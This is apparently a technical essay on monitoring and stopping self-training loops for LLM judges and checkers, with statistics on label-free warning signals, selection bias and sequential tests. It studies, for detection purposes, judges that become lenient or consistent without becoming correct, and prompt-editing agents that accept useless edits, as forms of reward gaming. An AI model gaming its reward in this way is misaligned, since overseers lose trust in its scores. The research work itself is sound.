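Liu and colleagues' explanation for the wide range doesn't fit their own data. They say that $e$ rose by about 0.15 every ten steps after step 130, but the average errors they report imply a rise of only 0.07 in seventy steps, from 0.26 to 0.33. At the claimed rate, $e$ would have passed its maximum of 1 by step 180. A sudden jump just after step 130 is also unlikely, because it would have lowered PAV by about 0.09 at step 140, which they include in the plateau around the peak. When they recalculated PAV on three overlapping subsets of the prompts, it was highest at step 140 on one of them.

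Between steps 130 and 200, accuracy rose by 0.022 and fidelity fell by 0.0725. Step 130 therefore has the higher index whenever fidelity gets more than about 0.3 times the weight of accuracy.

### Checking the order directly

A more direct test is to ask whether the checker ranks the judge's evaluations of the same answer correctly. Take every pair of evaluations of the same answer that deserve different scores. Count the pairs the checker puts in the right order, subtract those it puts in the wrong order, and divide by the number of pairs:

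$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all pairs that deserve different scores}}$$

Pairs that the checker scores equally count only in the denominator. The index is 1 if the checker orders every pair correctly, −1 if it reverses every pair, and 0 if it gives every evaluation the same score. The table compares four checkers on an answer with four rules, where the judge's evaluations deserve scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

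| Checker's scores | Average error | Fidelity | Right, wrong, tied | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 6, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 6 | 0.00 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 5, 1, 0 | 0.67 |

PAV gives the first three checkers the same score, although the first would train the judge perfectly and the third wouldn't train it at all. It gives the fourth checker the highest score, even though that checker would push the judge away from its second-best evaluation.

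The pairs must come from the same answer, because a correlation across all prompts rises when the checker gives lower scores on prompts that the judge finds hard. Group-relative training doesn't use that information, since it compares evaluations only within a group. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoint at which the checker's scores correlated best with the gold scores, and for the Qwen model this picked step 200, the worst choice in their comparison. That result is still a reason for caution about rank agreement. If the late checker had its best correlation while its average error was growing, some of that error may have been a harmless shift in its scores, and rank agreement might not have peaked near step 130 either. Until someone tests rank agreement as a stopping signal, it should supplement PAV rather than replace it.

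*JET* (2026), which uses a judge to improve programs that run AI agents, already reports the error in predicted rewards separately from the accuracy of the ranking. It also breaks the error down by outcome. Compared with the original judge, the improved judge had 23% to 25% lower error on partly completed tasks, but the original was more accurate on complete failures.

It is best to choose one rank measure before training, because an experimenter who has several could find support for more than one checkpoint. *GenRubric* (2026), a paper on training models to write grading criteria, reports several measures, including pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation closely related to the formula above. In one comparison, its 14-billion-parameter model had the best rank correlation, while its 8-billion-parameter model had the best pairwise accuracy.

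The spread of the checker's scores can't replace a check of their accuracy, because widely spread scores can still be in the wrong order. Measuring spread does need no labels, and it would expose a checker that always answers 4. When *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* trained its rubrics to agree with verified outcomes, average success rose from 72.3% to 74.8%. When it rewarded rubrics only for spreading the scores of different attempts, performance got worse.

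Rank agreement needs no labels beyond those PAV already uses. SV-HARD has 100 prompts with four evaluations each, which makes 600 pairs. If the judge's verdicts were independent and 74% accurate, about 350 of those pairs should get different scores. The real number is probably much lower, because a judge that misreads a rule once tends to misread it again. Writing eight evaluations per prompt, as RecurSE does in training, raises the total to 2,800 pairs and takes some extra computing time. However, pairs from the same prompt are not independent evidence. Prompts on which the judge makes the same mistake every time contribute no pairs that should get different scores, so the index must still include judge accuracy to catch those mistakes.

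When PAV and rank agreement disagree, whether to stop depends on the reason. If fidelity falls while rank agreement holds steady, the checker has probably become stricter or more lenient overall, and the training signal may still be sound as long as the scores haven't bunched at one end of the scale. If rank agreement falls towards zero, the reward is becoming less able to distinguish better evaluations from worse ones, which is a reason to stop even if PAV is still rising.

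## Warning signs that need no labels

The loop run by Liu and colleagues produced 2,560 evaluations, each with a checker score, in the ten steps between labelled checks. An experimenter can inspect the evaluations and scores at every step without paying for labels. They can show that the loop has broken, or has changed enough to need an early labelled check, but they can't show whether a verdict is right.

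| Signal | How to compute it | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and average over the text | A model narrowing to a few phrasings |
| Agreement | Take the share of attempts at a question that give the most common answer | One answer crowding out the others |
| Spread of scores | Take the standard deviation of the scores in each group, and count the groups where it is zero | A checker that gives everything the same score |
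| Distance from the starting model | Compare the probabilities that the two models give to the current model's answers | Large or sudden changes in behaviour |
| Length | Log the median, the longest 5%, and the share of outputs that reach the token limit | Padding, stubs and runaway reasoning |
| Positive verdicts | Take the share of YES or "accept" verdicts | Growing leniency |
| Unreadable outputs | Take the share of outputs in which a program finds no valid verdict or score | A breakdown of format |
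| Two readings of a preference | Compare the judge's stated verdict with the one implied by the model's probabilities | A judge at odds with what the model has learned |

### Entropy and agreement

Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. He et al. found that it fell faster when they trained on majority answers than on known answers. Entropy starts to fall while accuracy is still rising, so it drops before accuracy does. But entropy also falls in successful training, and nobody has established a level at which it becomes dangerous.

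High entropy doesn't show that training is going well. He and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models. The base versions started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner. With the self-certainty reward, sampling at a higher temperature kept entropy high but made the model's most confident answers less accurate. Repetitive text also lowers entropy without making the model surer of its answers, so repeated phrases need to be counted separately.

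Agreement, the share of a model's attempts at a question that give the most common answer, sets an upper limit on accuracy. If 45% of attempts give the most common answer, at most 45% are correct, because the correct answer can't be more common than the most common one. Average agreement across questions therefore limits average accuracy in the same way. However, a training loop that rewards agreement pushes this limit towards 100%, where it no longer rules out any level of accuracy.

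Agreement can approach 100% whether the answers are right or wrong, as two experiments by He and colleagues show. When they trained on only 32 problems, agreement quickly approached 100% and the answers stayed largely correct. When they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on all of DAPO, agreement reached 100% by step 180, but by step 200 almost none of the rewards matched the ones known answers would have given.

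Comparing answers to *different* questions could distinguish these cases. A model that has learned one stock answer will give the same final answer to most pairs of questions, whereas a model that has settled on a separate answer to each of 32 problems won't. The comparison would miss a model that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each question.

### Distance from the starting model

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

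$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where the average runs over training prompts $x$ and answers $y$ sampled from the current model. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. After 600 steps, He and colleagues' run on 32 problems had reached 0.057 and their run on 512 problems about twice that. Only the runs on 512 problems collapsed, so distance and collapse are related. But a factor of two leaves little room for a threshold, and the threshold would probably differ for another model or dataset.

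A model's distance from its starting point also doesn't show whether the model is getting better or worse, since training on correct answers increases the distance too. A sudden jump is therefore more suspicious than a high value. When He and colleagues added a small penalty on this distance to majority-vote training, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made the training less steady.

### Scores that stop differing

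The model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, and a lenient checker can produce many such groups. If the checker gives each evaluation a 4 with 95% probability and a 3 otherwise, all eight scores will be equal in 66% of groups, so about 21 of the 32 prompts in a training step are wasted. In most of the remaining groups, exactly one evaluation got a 3, so the training signal depends on a few isolated scores, which may well be noise.

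The share of groups whose scores are all the same directly measures how much of the training signal is left. In Liu and colleagues' main run, though, it would probably have given a late warning, since they report uniform scores only from step 160 on. It also can't show whether the scores are in the right order.

### Length and unreadable outputs

Length often changes early, because a judge's bias toward long or short answers affects every update. It still needs monitoring when the reward includes a correction for it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on its own verdicts about moral arguments and penalised each answer for being longer than the others in its group. The answers still grew from 780 words to 1,078. If every answer in a group gets 300 words longer, each one's length relative to the group average stays the same and so does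 the penalty, which means this drift is visible only in the raw length.

Outputs can also become unreadable because they are too long. Late in training, Liu and colleagues' checker ran out of tokens before giving a score. Since this happens only when an output reaches the token limit, the length of the longest outputs should start rising before the share of unreadable ones does.

The share of unreadable outputs is a late warning sign. A rule to stop after a 5% drop in readable checker scores would have ended Liu and colleagues' run at step 160, thirty steps after the checkpoint they kept. The same rule applied to the judge's verdicts would never have stopped the run, because at least 99% of them stayed readable for all 200 steps. A judge's verdicts can stay readable long after they have started to get worse.

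The count of well-formed evaluations is still worth keeping because it takes almost no extra work and a large drop is a clear warning sign. Liu and colleagues' loop excludes malformed evaluations from the update, so a surge in them would also shrink the training data without showing up in the average reward.

### The share of positive verdicts

When both judge and checker answered YES or NO in Liu and colleagues' loop, the judge's share of YES verdicts rose by 6 points in 90 steps while its accuracy stayed flat. In the version with a separate score, the share hardly changed and accuracy improved. Someone without labels could have identified the faulty design by tracking the share of YES verdicts.

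If the loop also trains the model that writes the answers, a rise in positive verdicts might mean that the answers have improved. To rule that out, the experimenter can have each new checkpoint judge the same batch of old, unlabelled answers. Those answers don't change, so any rise must come from the judge, which has either become more lenient or stopped being too harsh.

This test misses errors that cancel out. If the judge wrongly changes ten verdicts to YES and ten others to NO, the share of YES verdicts stays the same. It also misses new mistakes that are harder to spot, as in Zhou's self-graded mathematics runs.

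### Two readings of one preference

A model trained with DPO contains a second judge. Its *implicit reward* for an answer is how much more probable training has made that answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we compare two answers. Suppose answer A's log-probability has risen from −84 to −80 and answer B's from −61 to −60. A has the higher implicit reward because it gained 4 and B only 1, even though B is still more probable. This comparison uses only the probabilities that two models give to existing answers, so we don't need to generate new text.

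*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared this reading with the verdicts the model gave when prompted to judge. The team, which was not involved in the self-graded mathematics runs, trained Mistral-7B for three rounds, following Yuan and colleagues. The table shows how often the two readings differed on which answer was better.

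| Round | Pairs the model had just trained on | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

Two coins would disagree as often. We can work out what this implies about accuracy. If the readings disagree on a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate $D$ can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

$$D \le e_1 + e_2$$

With 52.5% disagreement, the two readings are wrong at least 26% of the time on average. If their errors are independent, the result is worse, because then

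$$1 - 2D = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

and disagreement of 50% is possible only if at least one of them is guessing.

Consistency measures give an upper bound on accuracy but no lower bound. If the two readings always agree, they could both be right on every pair or both wrong on every pair. Similarly, if a judge shown each pair in both orders reverses 30% of its verdicts, its balanced accuracy is at most 85%, but if it never reverses any, its accuracy could be anything.

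Disagreement also doesn't show which reading is wrong. On pairs the model has just trained on, the implicit reward should roughly match the previous round's labels, so Zhou and colleagues think disagreement there mostly means the current judge contradicts the previous one. Either the judge has improved and the old labels were bad, or it hasn't and the new labels are bad. Answer length could also contribute to the disagreement, since the implicit reward adds up changes over every token. Disagreement was near 50% from the first round, so it had little room to rise and could hardly have been a useful warning of a later decline.

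#### When consistency becomes the target

Zhou and colleagues then trained the two readings to agree, and ran DPO only on pairs where they did. They report a 14% improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. *SERL* ranks four answers using the judge's verdicts, then scores each verdict +1 if it agrees with the ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. After a few dozen training steps, the length-corrected win rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

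Training for consistency can be useful. But a judge that always prefers the more confident-sounding answer will give verdicts that all fit a single ranking by confidence, so it earns the full reward for consistency whether or not the answers it prefers are right. Once a loop trains for one kind of consistency, we should expect that kind to rise whatever happens to accuracy, so it can't be used to monitor the same loop.

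### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. measure a model by how many steps it can train on its own majority answers before it collapses. Their *reward accuracy* is the share of attempts that receive the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the known answer. The *Model Collapse Step* is the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%.

Researchers measured the Model Collapse Step for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They then trained each model for one pass over the DAPO dataset with known answers and recorded how much it improved on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Models that took longer to collapse improved more. The Model Collapse Step predicted the improvement better than a common alternative, the gap between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one. That alternative also fails on multiple-choice questions, where enough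 guesses will include the right option.

With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The test took about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for the training it predicts, in which all seven models learn from known answers. The results fall into two clusters, with nothing between 22 and 112 steps. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between the clusters, in which case the test would be less useful for choosing between two similar models.

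The test needs some ground-truth labels, although He et al. say it needs none. The training uses no labels, but finding the step requires measuring reward accuracy, which compares each reward with the known answer. A few hundred labelled problems would probably be enough.

The Model Collapse Step, which He et al. define as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, also comes too late to be a good place to stop. Every attempt gets the correct reward when the majority answer is right, but when it is wrong, only attempts that give a different wrong answer do. For reward accuracy to fall below 1%, the majority answer must therefore be wrong on more than 99% of problems, with almost no attempts giving a different wrong answer. He et al. describe this step as the point where sharpening turns from helpful to harmful, but the model is already ruined by then.

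The number of steps doesn't carry over to other settings either. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 attempts per question led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 attempts within 220, while 8 attempts stayed stable for a full pass over the data. The ranking of the models changed less than the step counts. A trial run can therefore help choose a model, and an early collapse is a reason to schedule the first labelled check soon. This evidence comes from majority voting, so we don't know how well it applies to a model that grades its own answers.

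### A model that became consistent but not more correct

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide the clearest example of a consistency measure improving while correctness didn't. They collected 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. Gemma-4 E4B, a small open-weight model from Google, argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism.

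For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs for quality, in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie, which is the standard protection against position bias. The results became the reward, and every update changed the judge's weights.

After two passes over the data, the experimenters tested the model on three benchmarks unlike the training dilemmas.

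| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its choice in an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show the model becoming more consistent and more direct. Anyone who monitored only those rows would have missed that it was just as likely as before to take the narrator's side, slightly more likely to accept a questionable premise, and worse on the one test with an answer key. Its score on that test fell by 3.1 points, with an error margin that excludes zero. A larger, frozen model confirmed the changes in indirectness and framing. In two further runs, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained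 the model's hidden reasoning, the model showed the same gain in consistency but took the narrator's side more often than in the main run.

This kind of consistency is also easy to get without any learning. When the experimenters gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, it changed its choice in only 2.1% of dilemmas but accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. Even arbitrary examples reduced the share of dilemmas in which it changed its choice to 4.3%.

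The third row of the table is a consistency test, since the model can't be right to side with both parties to the same conflict. It needs no gold labels, and it exposed a problem that swapping the options had missed. So a model passing one kind of consistency test is little evidence that it will pass another.

The role in which we test the model also matters. The experimenters had the same model compare 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments before and after training. It became a less consistent judge, with the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the arguments rising from 29.9% to 38.5%. On pairs that it decided consistently both before and after, it agreed with human ratings about as often as it had before (82.2% compared with 82.4%). But it left 47.3% of all pairs undecided, up from 33.5%. If it still got 78.5% of its decided pairs right, its accuracy would have fallen from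 69% to about 65%, with half credit for undecided pairs. The label-free test of the model as a judge therefore gave a warning, while the same test of its moral choices suggested no problem.

The experimenters trained only one small model, ran each version once, and scored each fable against a single reference moral. They rewarded the model for arguing well, which didn't directly favour choosing the right moral. The experiment therefore doesn't show that consistency usually rises without correctness. But anyone who wants to treat rising consistency as proof that a loop is still improving needs labels to rule out cases like this one.

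### Using the signals

Because label-free signals can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, an experimenter should use them only to act sooner than planned. Some readings justify halting the run at once:

- Most groups of scores have no spread, so there is almost nothing left to learn from.
- The share of unreadable outputs jumps.
- The model gives the same final answer to unrelated questions.

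Halting on these grounds does little harm, because the run can resume from a saved checkpoint after a false alarm. Other signs are ambiguous and should trigger an immediate check against labelled data instead. These include a sudden jump in distance from the starting model, a steady change in raw answer length, more positive verdicts on a fixed batch of old answers, and more verdicts that flip when the judge is given a pair in the other order. A false alarm here only adds one check, so the thresholds can be sensitive.

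Normal readings shouldn't delay or replace a scheduled check. In Liu and colleagues' run, an experimenter who waited for unreadable outputs before running a labelled check would have had no measurement showing that step 130 was the checkpoint to keep.

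## Deciding from noisy, repeated measurements

A 200-step run checked against labelled data every ten steps produces twenty noisy readings, so picking the checkpoint with the highest reading selects for luck as well as quality.

### Why the highest reading is too high

Suppose two checkpoints both have a true index of 0.70, and each check reads either 0.67 or 0.73 with equal probability. Each reading is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.73 unless both come out low. Both come out low a quarter of the time, so the higher reading averages 0.715. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, explains that the maximum is a convex function, so in general the average of the highest reading is at least as large as the highest of the averages. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

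Liu and colleagues show that their estimate of PAV, the index that combines judge accuracy with checker fidelity, is unbiased at any fixed checkpoint. That would apply to step 130 if someone had picked it before the run, but not if they picked it because PAV was highest there. The 95% interval at step 130 runs from 0.685 to 0.797, which implies a standard error of about 0.029. For $n$ equally good checkpoints, the highest reading exceeds the truth by an average of

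$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error, $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two readings, and $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal numbers. It is 0.56 for two readings, 1.27 for six, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Twenty independent readings would therefore lift the maximum by about 0.05. PAV was only 0.04 higher at step 130 than at step 200, so luck alone could produce a peak of roughly that size.

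The real bias is probably smaller. Every check uses the same 100 prompts, so if those prompts happen to be easy, all the readings rise together and the ranking stays the same. With a correlation of 0.8, the lift falls to about 0.024. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) also finds that the bias is largest when all the candidates are equally good and shrinks when one is truly better. The checkpoints in this run were clearly not equally good, since PAV rose by 0.145 between the start and step 130, about 3.6 standard errors even if we treat the two readings as independent. The judge and checker therefore almost certainly improved, but the position of the peak is much less certain.

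### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

PAV at step 200 was about 0.70, which lies inside the interval for step 130, but the two checkpoints could still differ in quality. The interval reflects how much PAV would vary with other prompts, and much of that variation would affect both checkpoints alike. Comparing them requires the uncertainty in the difference between their PAVs, which a paired bootstrap estimates.

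1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the held-out set, allowing repeats, and take all the evaluations of each one.
2. Compute the index for both checkpoints on those prompts and subtract.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range for the difference excludes zero, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues resampled whole prompts 10,000 times to get their interval at step 130. A paired comparison with step 200 would have taken little extra work, but they don't report one.

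If the standard error is 0.029 at both steps and the readings are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.040. For the confidence interval around a gap of 0.042 to exclude zero, that standard error would have to fall to about 0.021, which requires a correlation of at least 0.72 between the two readings. This is plausible on identical prompts, but the judge changed a good deal in those 70 steps. Reusing the prompts would also slightly favour step 130, because it was singled out for having the highest reading on them.

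Liu and colleagues checked whether the peak depended on a few prompts. They split the 100 prompts into thirds, left out one third at a time, and recalculated PAV on the rest. The peak came at steps 140, 130 and 130 for the Qwen model and at steps 160, 170 and 160 for Gemma. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because any two of the reduced sets share half their prompts. All three results for each model also come from one training run, so they can't show whether a second run would peak in the same place.

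The paper concludes that PAV identifies a plateau of good checkpoints, from step 120 to step 140 for the Qwen model, rather than a single best step. Yet its algorithm returns only the checkpoint with the highest reading. The paper also acknowledges that checking repeatedly raises the risk of error, and it leaves a formal sequential rule to future work.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to fix the number of training steps in advance and keep the last checkpoint. Since nobody selects a checkpoint by its score, the final held-out score has no selection bias. But the experimenter has to guess where the peak will be. With the same training settings, PAV peaked at step 130 for the Qwen model and step 160 for Gemma, so a step count tuned on one model would have missed the other's peak.

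Running to the end of the budget and keeping the checkpoint with the highest value avoids that guess. One bad reading can't end the run, and a late improvement can still be selected. However, this rule always uses the whole budget, and the measured score of the checkpoint it keeps is an overestimate.

*Patience* rules save computing time. With a patience of two, training ends after two checks in a row without a new high, and the experimenter goes back to the best checkpoint so far. *Don't stop me now* (2026) describes a classic study in which Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria across several tasks. In those experiments, on small neural networks, slower criteria improved generalisation by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. Prechelt's first class of criteria uses the *generalisation loss*, which *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) defines as the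 percentage by which the current validation error $E_t$ exceeds the lowest so far:

$$GL_t = 100\left(\frac{E_t}{\min_{s \le t} E_s} - 1\right)$$

Training stops when the loss passes a threshold. For an index such as PAV, where higher is better, 1 minus the index can serve as the error.

The main danger of a patience rule is a false stop. Suppose the true index is still rising by 0.01 per check, and the difference between two readings has a standard error of 0.015. The next reading will be lower than the current one about 25% of the time, and the next two will both be lower about 5% of the time. A patience of one will therefore often end a run that is still improving.

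A lucky high reading makes this worse, because later checkpoints have to beat a score that overstates how good the earlier one was. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, discuss the same effect, which they call *lock-in*, in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions. Their experiments don't isolate how much difference it makes.

#### Testing for a gain or for a decline

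A paired test accounts for the size of the noise. An experimenter can use it to test for gains and replace the kept checkpoint only when a new one is clearly better, or to test for decline and continue training until the current checkpoint is clearly worse than the kept one.

Both uses involve many tests, and a test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if we run it once. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated a fair coin and tested it for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs.

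If the held-out readings don't influence training, the experimenter can correct for every possible comparison in advance. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, the same 190 whatever the readings are. Testing each pair at a level of 0.05/190 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whichever pairs the experimenter ends up comparing. But the stricter test makes real differences harder to detect. If the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.015, it would have to be about 0.055 instead of 0.029 to pass.

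#### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Another approach treats the test as a series of bets. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses it to decide whether to accept an edit to an agent's prompt. We can turn it into a test for decline.

The experimenter starts with a stake of $E = 1$ and goes through held-out prompts one at a time, comparing the kept checkpoint with the current one. Prompts on which they do equally well don't count. On each of the others, the experimenter bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the stake that the kept checkpoint does better:

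$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} E(1+\lambda) & \text{if the kept checkpoint does better} \\ E(1-\lambda) & \text{if the current checkpoint does better} \end{cases}$$

If the current checkpoint is at least as likely to win each comparison as to lose it, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that this holds however the experimenter decides when to stop. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting in *PACE*, eight wins in a row against the current checkpoint are enough to reach it.

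In the coin simulation, a test of this type gave false alarms in 3.1% of runs. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) adds that evidence of this kind from different times can be multiplied and remain valid, while ordinary p-values become invalid when the data determine when to stop. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar bet to detect drift.

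The betting test's guarantee, however, requires fresh prompts. ZayxShawn limits it to one candidate at a time, and Hu and Tang note that it fails when a loop reuses the same prompts for later candidates. Carrying the stake through twenty checks with 100 new prompts each would take 2,000 labelled prompts. The corrected paired test needs only one set, so it is better suited to a loop with few labels. The betting test also ignores how much better a checkpoint does on each prompt.

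### A run of six checks

Consider an invented run with a budget of six checks. The index weights fidelity twice as heavily as accuracy, as PAV does.

| Check | Judge accuracy | Checker fidelity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.730 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.740 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.713 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.677 |

If the difference between any two readings has a standard error of 0.015, a single paired comparison has to show a difference of more than 0.029.

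| Rule | Stops at check | Keeps check | Index of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of six checks | 6 | 6 | 0.677 |
| Highest index | 6 | 4 | 0.740 |
| Highest accuracy | 6 | 4 or 5 | 0.740 or 0.713 |
| Patience of one check | 5 | 4 | 0.740 |
| Patience of two checks | 6 | 4 | 0.740 |
| Generalisation loss above 5% | 5 | 4 | 0.740 |
| Generalisation loss above 20% | 6 | 4 | 0.740 |
| Paired test for gains, patience of two | 5 | 3 | 0.730 |
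| Paired test for decline | 6 | 4 | 0.740 |
| Betting test for decline, fresh prompts | 6 | 4 | 0.740 |

The generalisation loss is measured against the lowest error, which is 1 − 0.740 = 0.260. The error is 0.287 at check 5, a loss of 10%, and 0.323 at check 6, a loss of 24%.

The paired test for gains accepts check 2, which is 0.050 better than check 1, and check 3, which is 0.040 better than check 2. Check 4 is only 0.010 better than check 3, so the rule keeps check 3 and stops after a second check without a clear gain. Correcting for all 15 pairs would raise the required difference to 0.044. The rule would then reject check 3 but accept check 4, which is 0.050 better than check 2. A stricter threshold can therefore make the rule select a later checkpoint.

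Under the paired test for decline, training continues past check 5, which is 0.027 below the peak, and stops at check 6, which is 0.063 below it. Check 6 would also fail the corrected test.

The betting test needs results on individual prompts, so the six index values aren't enough. Suppose that at each check the two checkpoints differ on 40 fresh prompts, and that check 4 beats check 5 on 24 of its 40 and check 6 on 30 of its 40. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake is 0.26 after check 5 and 48 after check 6, which passes the threshold of 20. The stake fell at first, even though check 4 won most of the comparisons, because betting half of it is too much for an advantage of 24 to 16. With a smaller fraction, the stake would have grown, but it would respond more slowly to a large decline.

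Most of these rules keep check 4, and they differ mainly in when training ends. Checks 4 and 5 tie on accuracy, so the experimenter should set a tie-breaking rule in advance. With this much noise, no rule can establish that check 4 is better than check 3. If the two are really equal, taking the higher reading overstates the index by about 0.006 on average.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

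Stopping late wastes only computing time if the experimenter saves earlier checkpoints. In Liu and colleagues' run, 70 of the 200 training steps (35%) came after step 130. If only the latest checkpoint is kept, stopping late also leaves the experimenter with a worse model. In the six-check run, stopping one check late would lower the index by 0.027, and stopping two checks late would lower it by 0.063.

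Stopping one check early would leave the result 0.010 worse, and stopping two checks early would leave it 0.050 worse. Saved copies can't recover this loss, because training ended before it produced the better checkpoint. The experimenter can resume training, but needs some reason to think that the run ended too soon. If copies are saved and computing is affordable, it is therefore better to risk stopping too late than too early. Risking an early stop makes more sense when other systems already use the latest model, for example to label their training data.

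Demanding clear proof of each gain can also lead to stopping too early. Experiments on agents that edit their own prompts give conflicting results on whether requiring such proof helps. ZayxShawn gave an agent one deliberately harmful instruction, which an edit could remove. Under a simple rule of accepting any edit with a higher score on 40 problems, the agent accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real gain. The betting test accepted only the useful edit. When the harmful instruction was milder, the betting test gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18. When no real gain was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

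Hu and Tang ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance, four combinations of model and task, and eight runs of each. They did not find the decline that *PACE* reports. On a question-classification task, requiring significance at the 5% level left the two models' final accuracy 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than the simple rule did. Two less strict rules ended about 2 points below the simple rule on average, which could be chance.

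The two results are compatible. Strict tests help when most changes are useless and hurt when many small gains are still available. A self-training loop usually moves from the second situation to the first, so a strict test for gains is most harmful early on. A test for decline fits the problem better. Editing prompts also differs from training weights, because an agent discards a rejected edit and tries another, while training continues from the current weights even if the experimenter keeps an older checkpoint.

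### How a held-out set wears out

Selection bias grows when the experimenter sees the result of one run, changes the learning rate or the checker's instructions, and measures the next run on the same held-out set. After five runs, the experimenter has a hundred readings to choose from. The later runs also depend on earlier results from the held-out set, so the experimenter may be fitting the settings to that set's peculiarities.

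*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of false improvement: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting new candidates to earlier results on the same data. Standard corrections for multiple tests account for picking and repetition but not adaptation, because they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

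Reusing a set inflates the score much more when the set is small. Hu and Tang reused one set for up to 20 generations of edits and compared the final score with accuracy on 600 separate questions. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the reused set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, where an agent revised a classification program for 200 rounds, a set of 2,000 examples overstated the final improvement by less than half a point under every rule.

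Reusing a test set is also often less harmful than worst-case theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a study of many machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The paper suggests that successful research agents use a fairly simple range of strategies, which limits how closely they can fit the peculiarities of one test set. By the same reasoning, choosing one of twenty checkpoints takes only 4.3 bits of information, so a single run should cause very little overfitting to the test set.

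#### Ways to make it last

The remedies limit what the experimenter learns from each look. The *reusable holdout*, from 2015, draws on differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that no single example affects them much. The *Ladder*, also from 2015, was designed for competition leaderboards and releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the previous best. It doesn't suit a stopping decision because it hides any decline. If the required improvement were 0.02, the six-check run would show 0.64, 0.69 and 0.73, and then 0.73 three more times.

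Sun and colleagues go further and reveal only whether a candidate replaces the current system. Their method, REUSE, then divides the permitted error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With one candidate per check, the error allowed at check $t$ after $p$ replacements is

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 0.0125 at the first check and about 0.00002 at the fifth after three replacements. With 1,000 answer pairs and 10% of verdicts changing, the smallest gain the method can reliably detect is, by their formula, 3.2 points at the first check and 4.8 points at the fifth.

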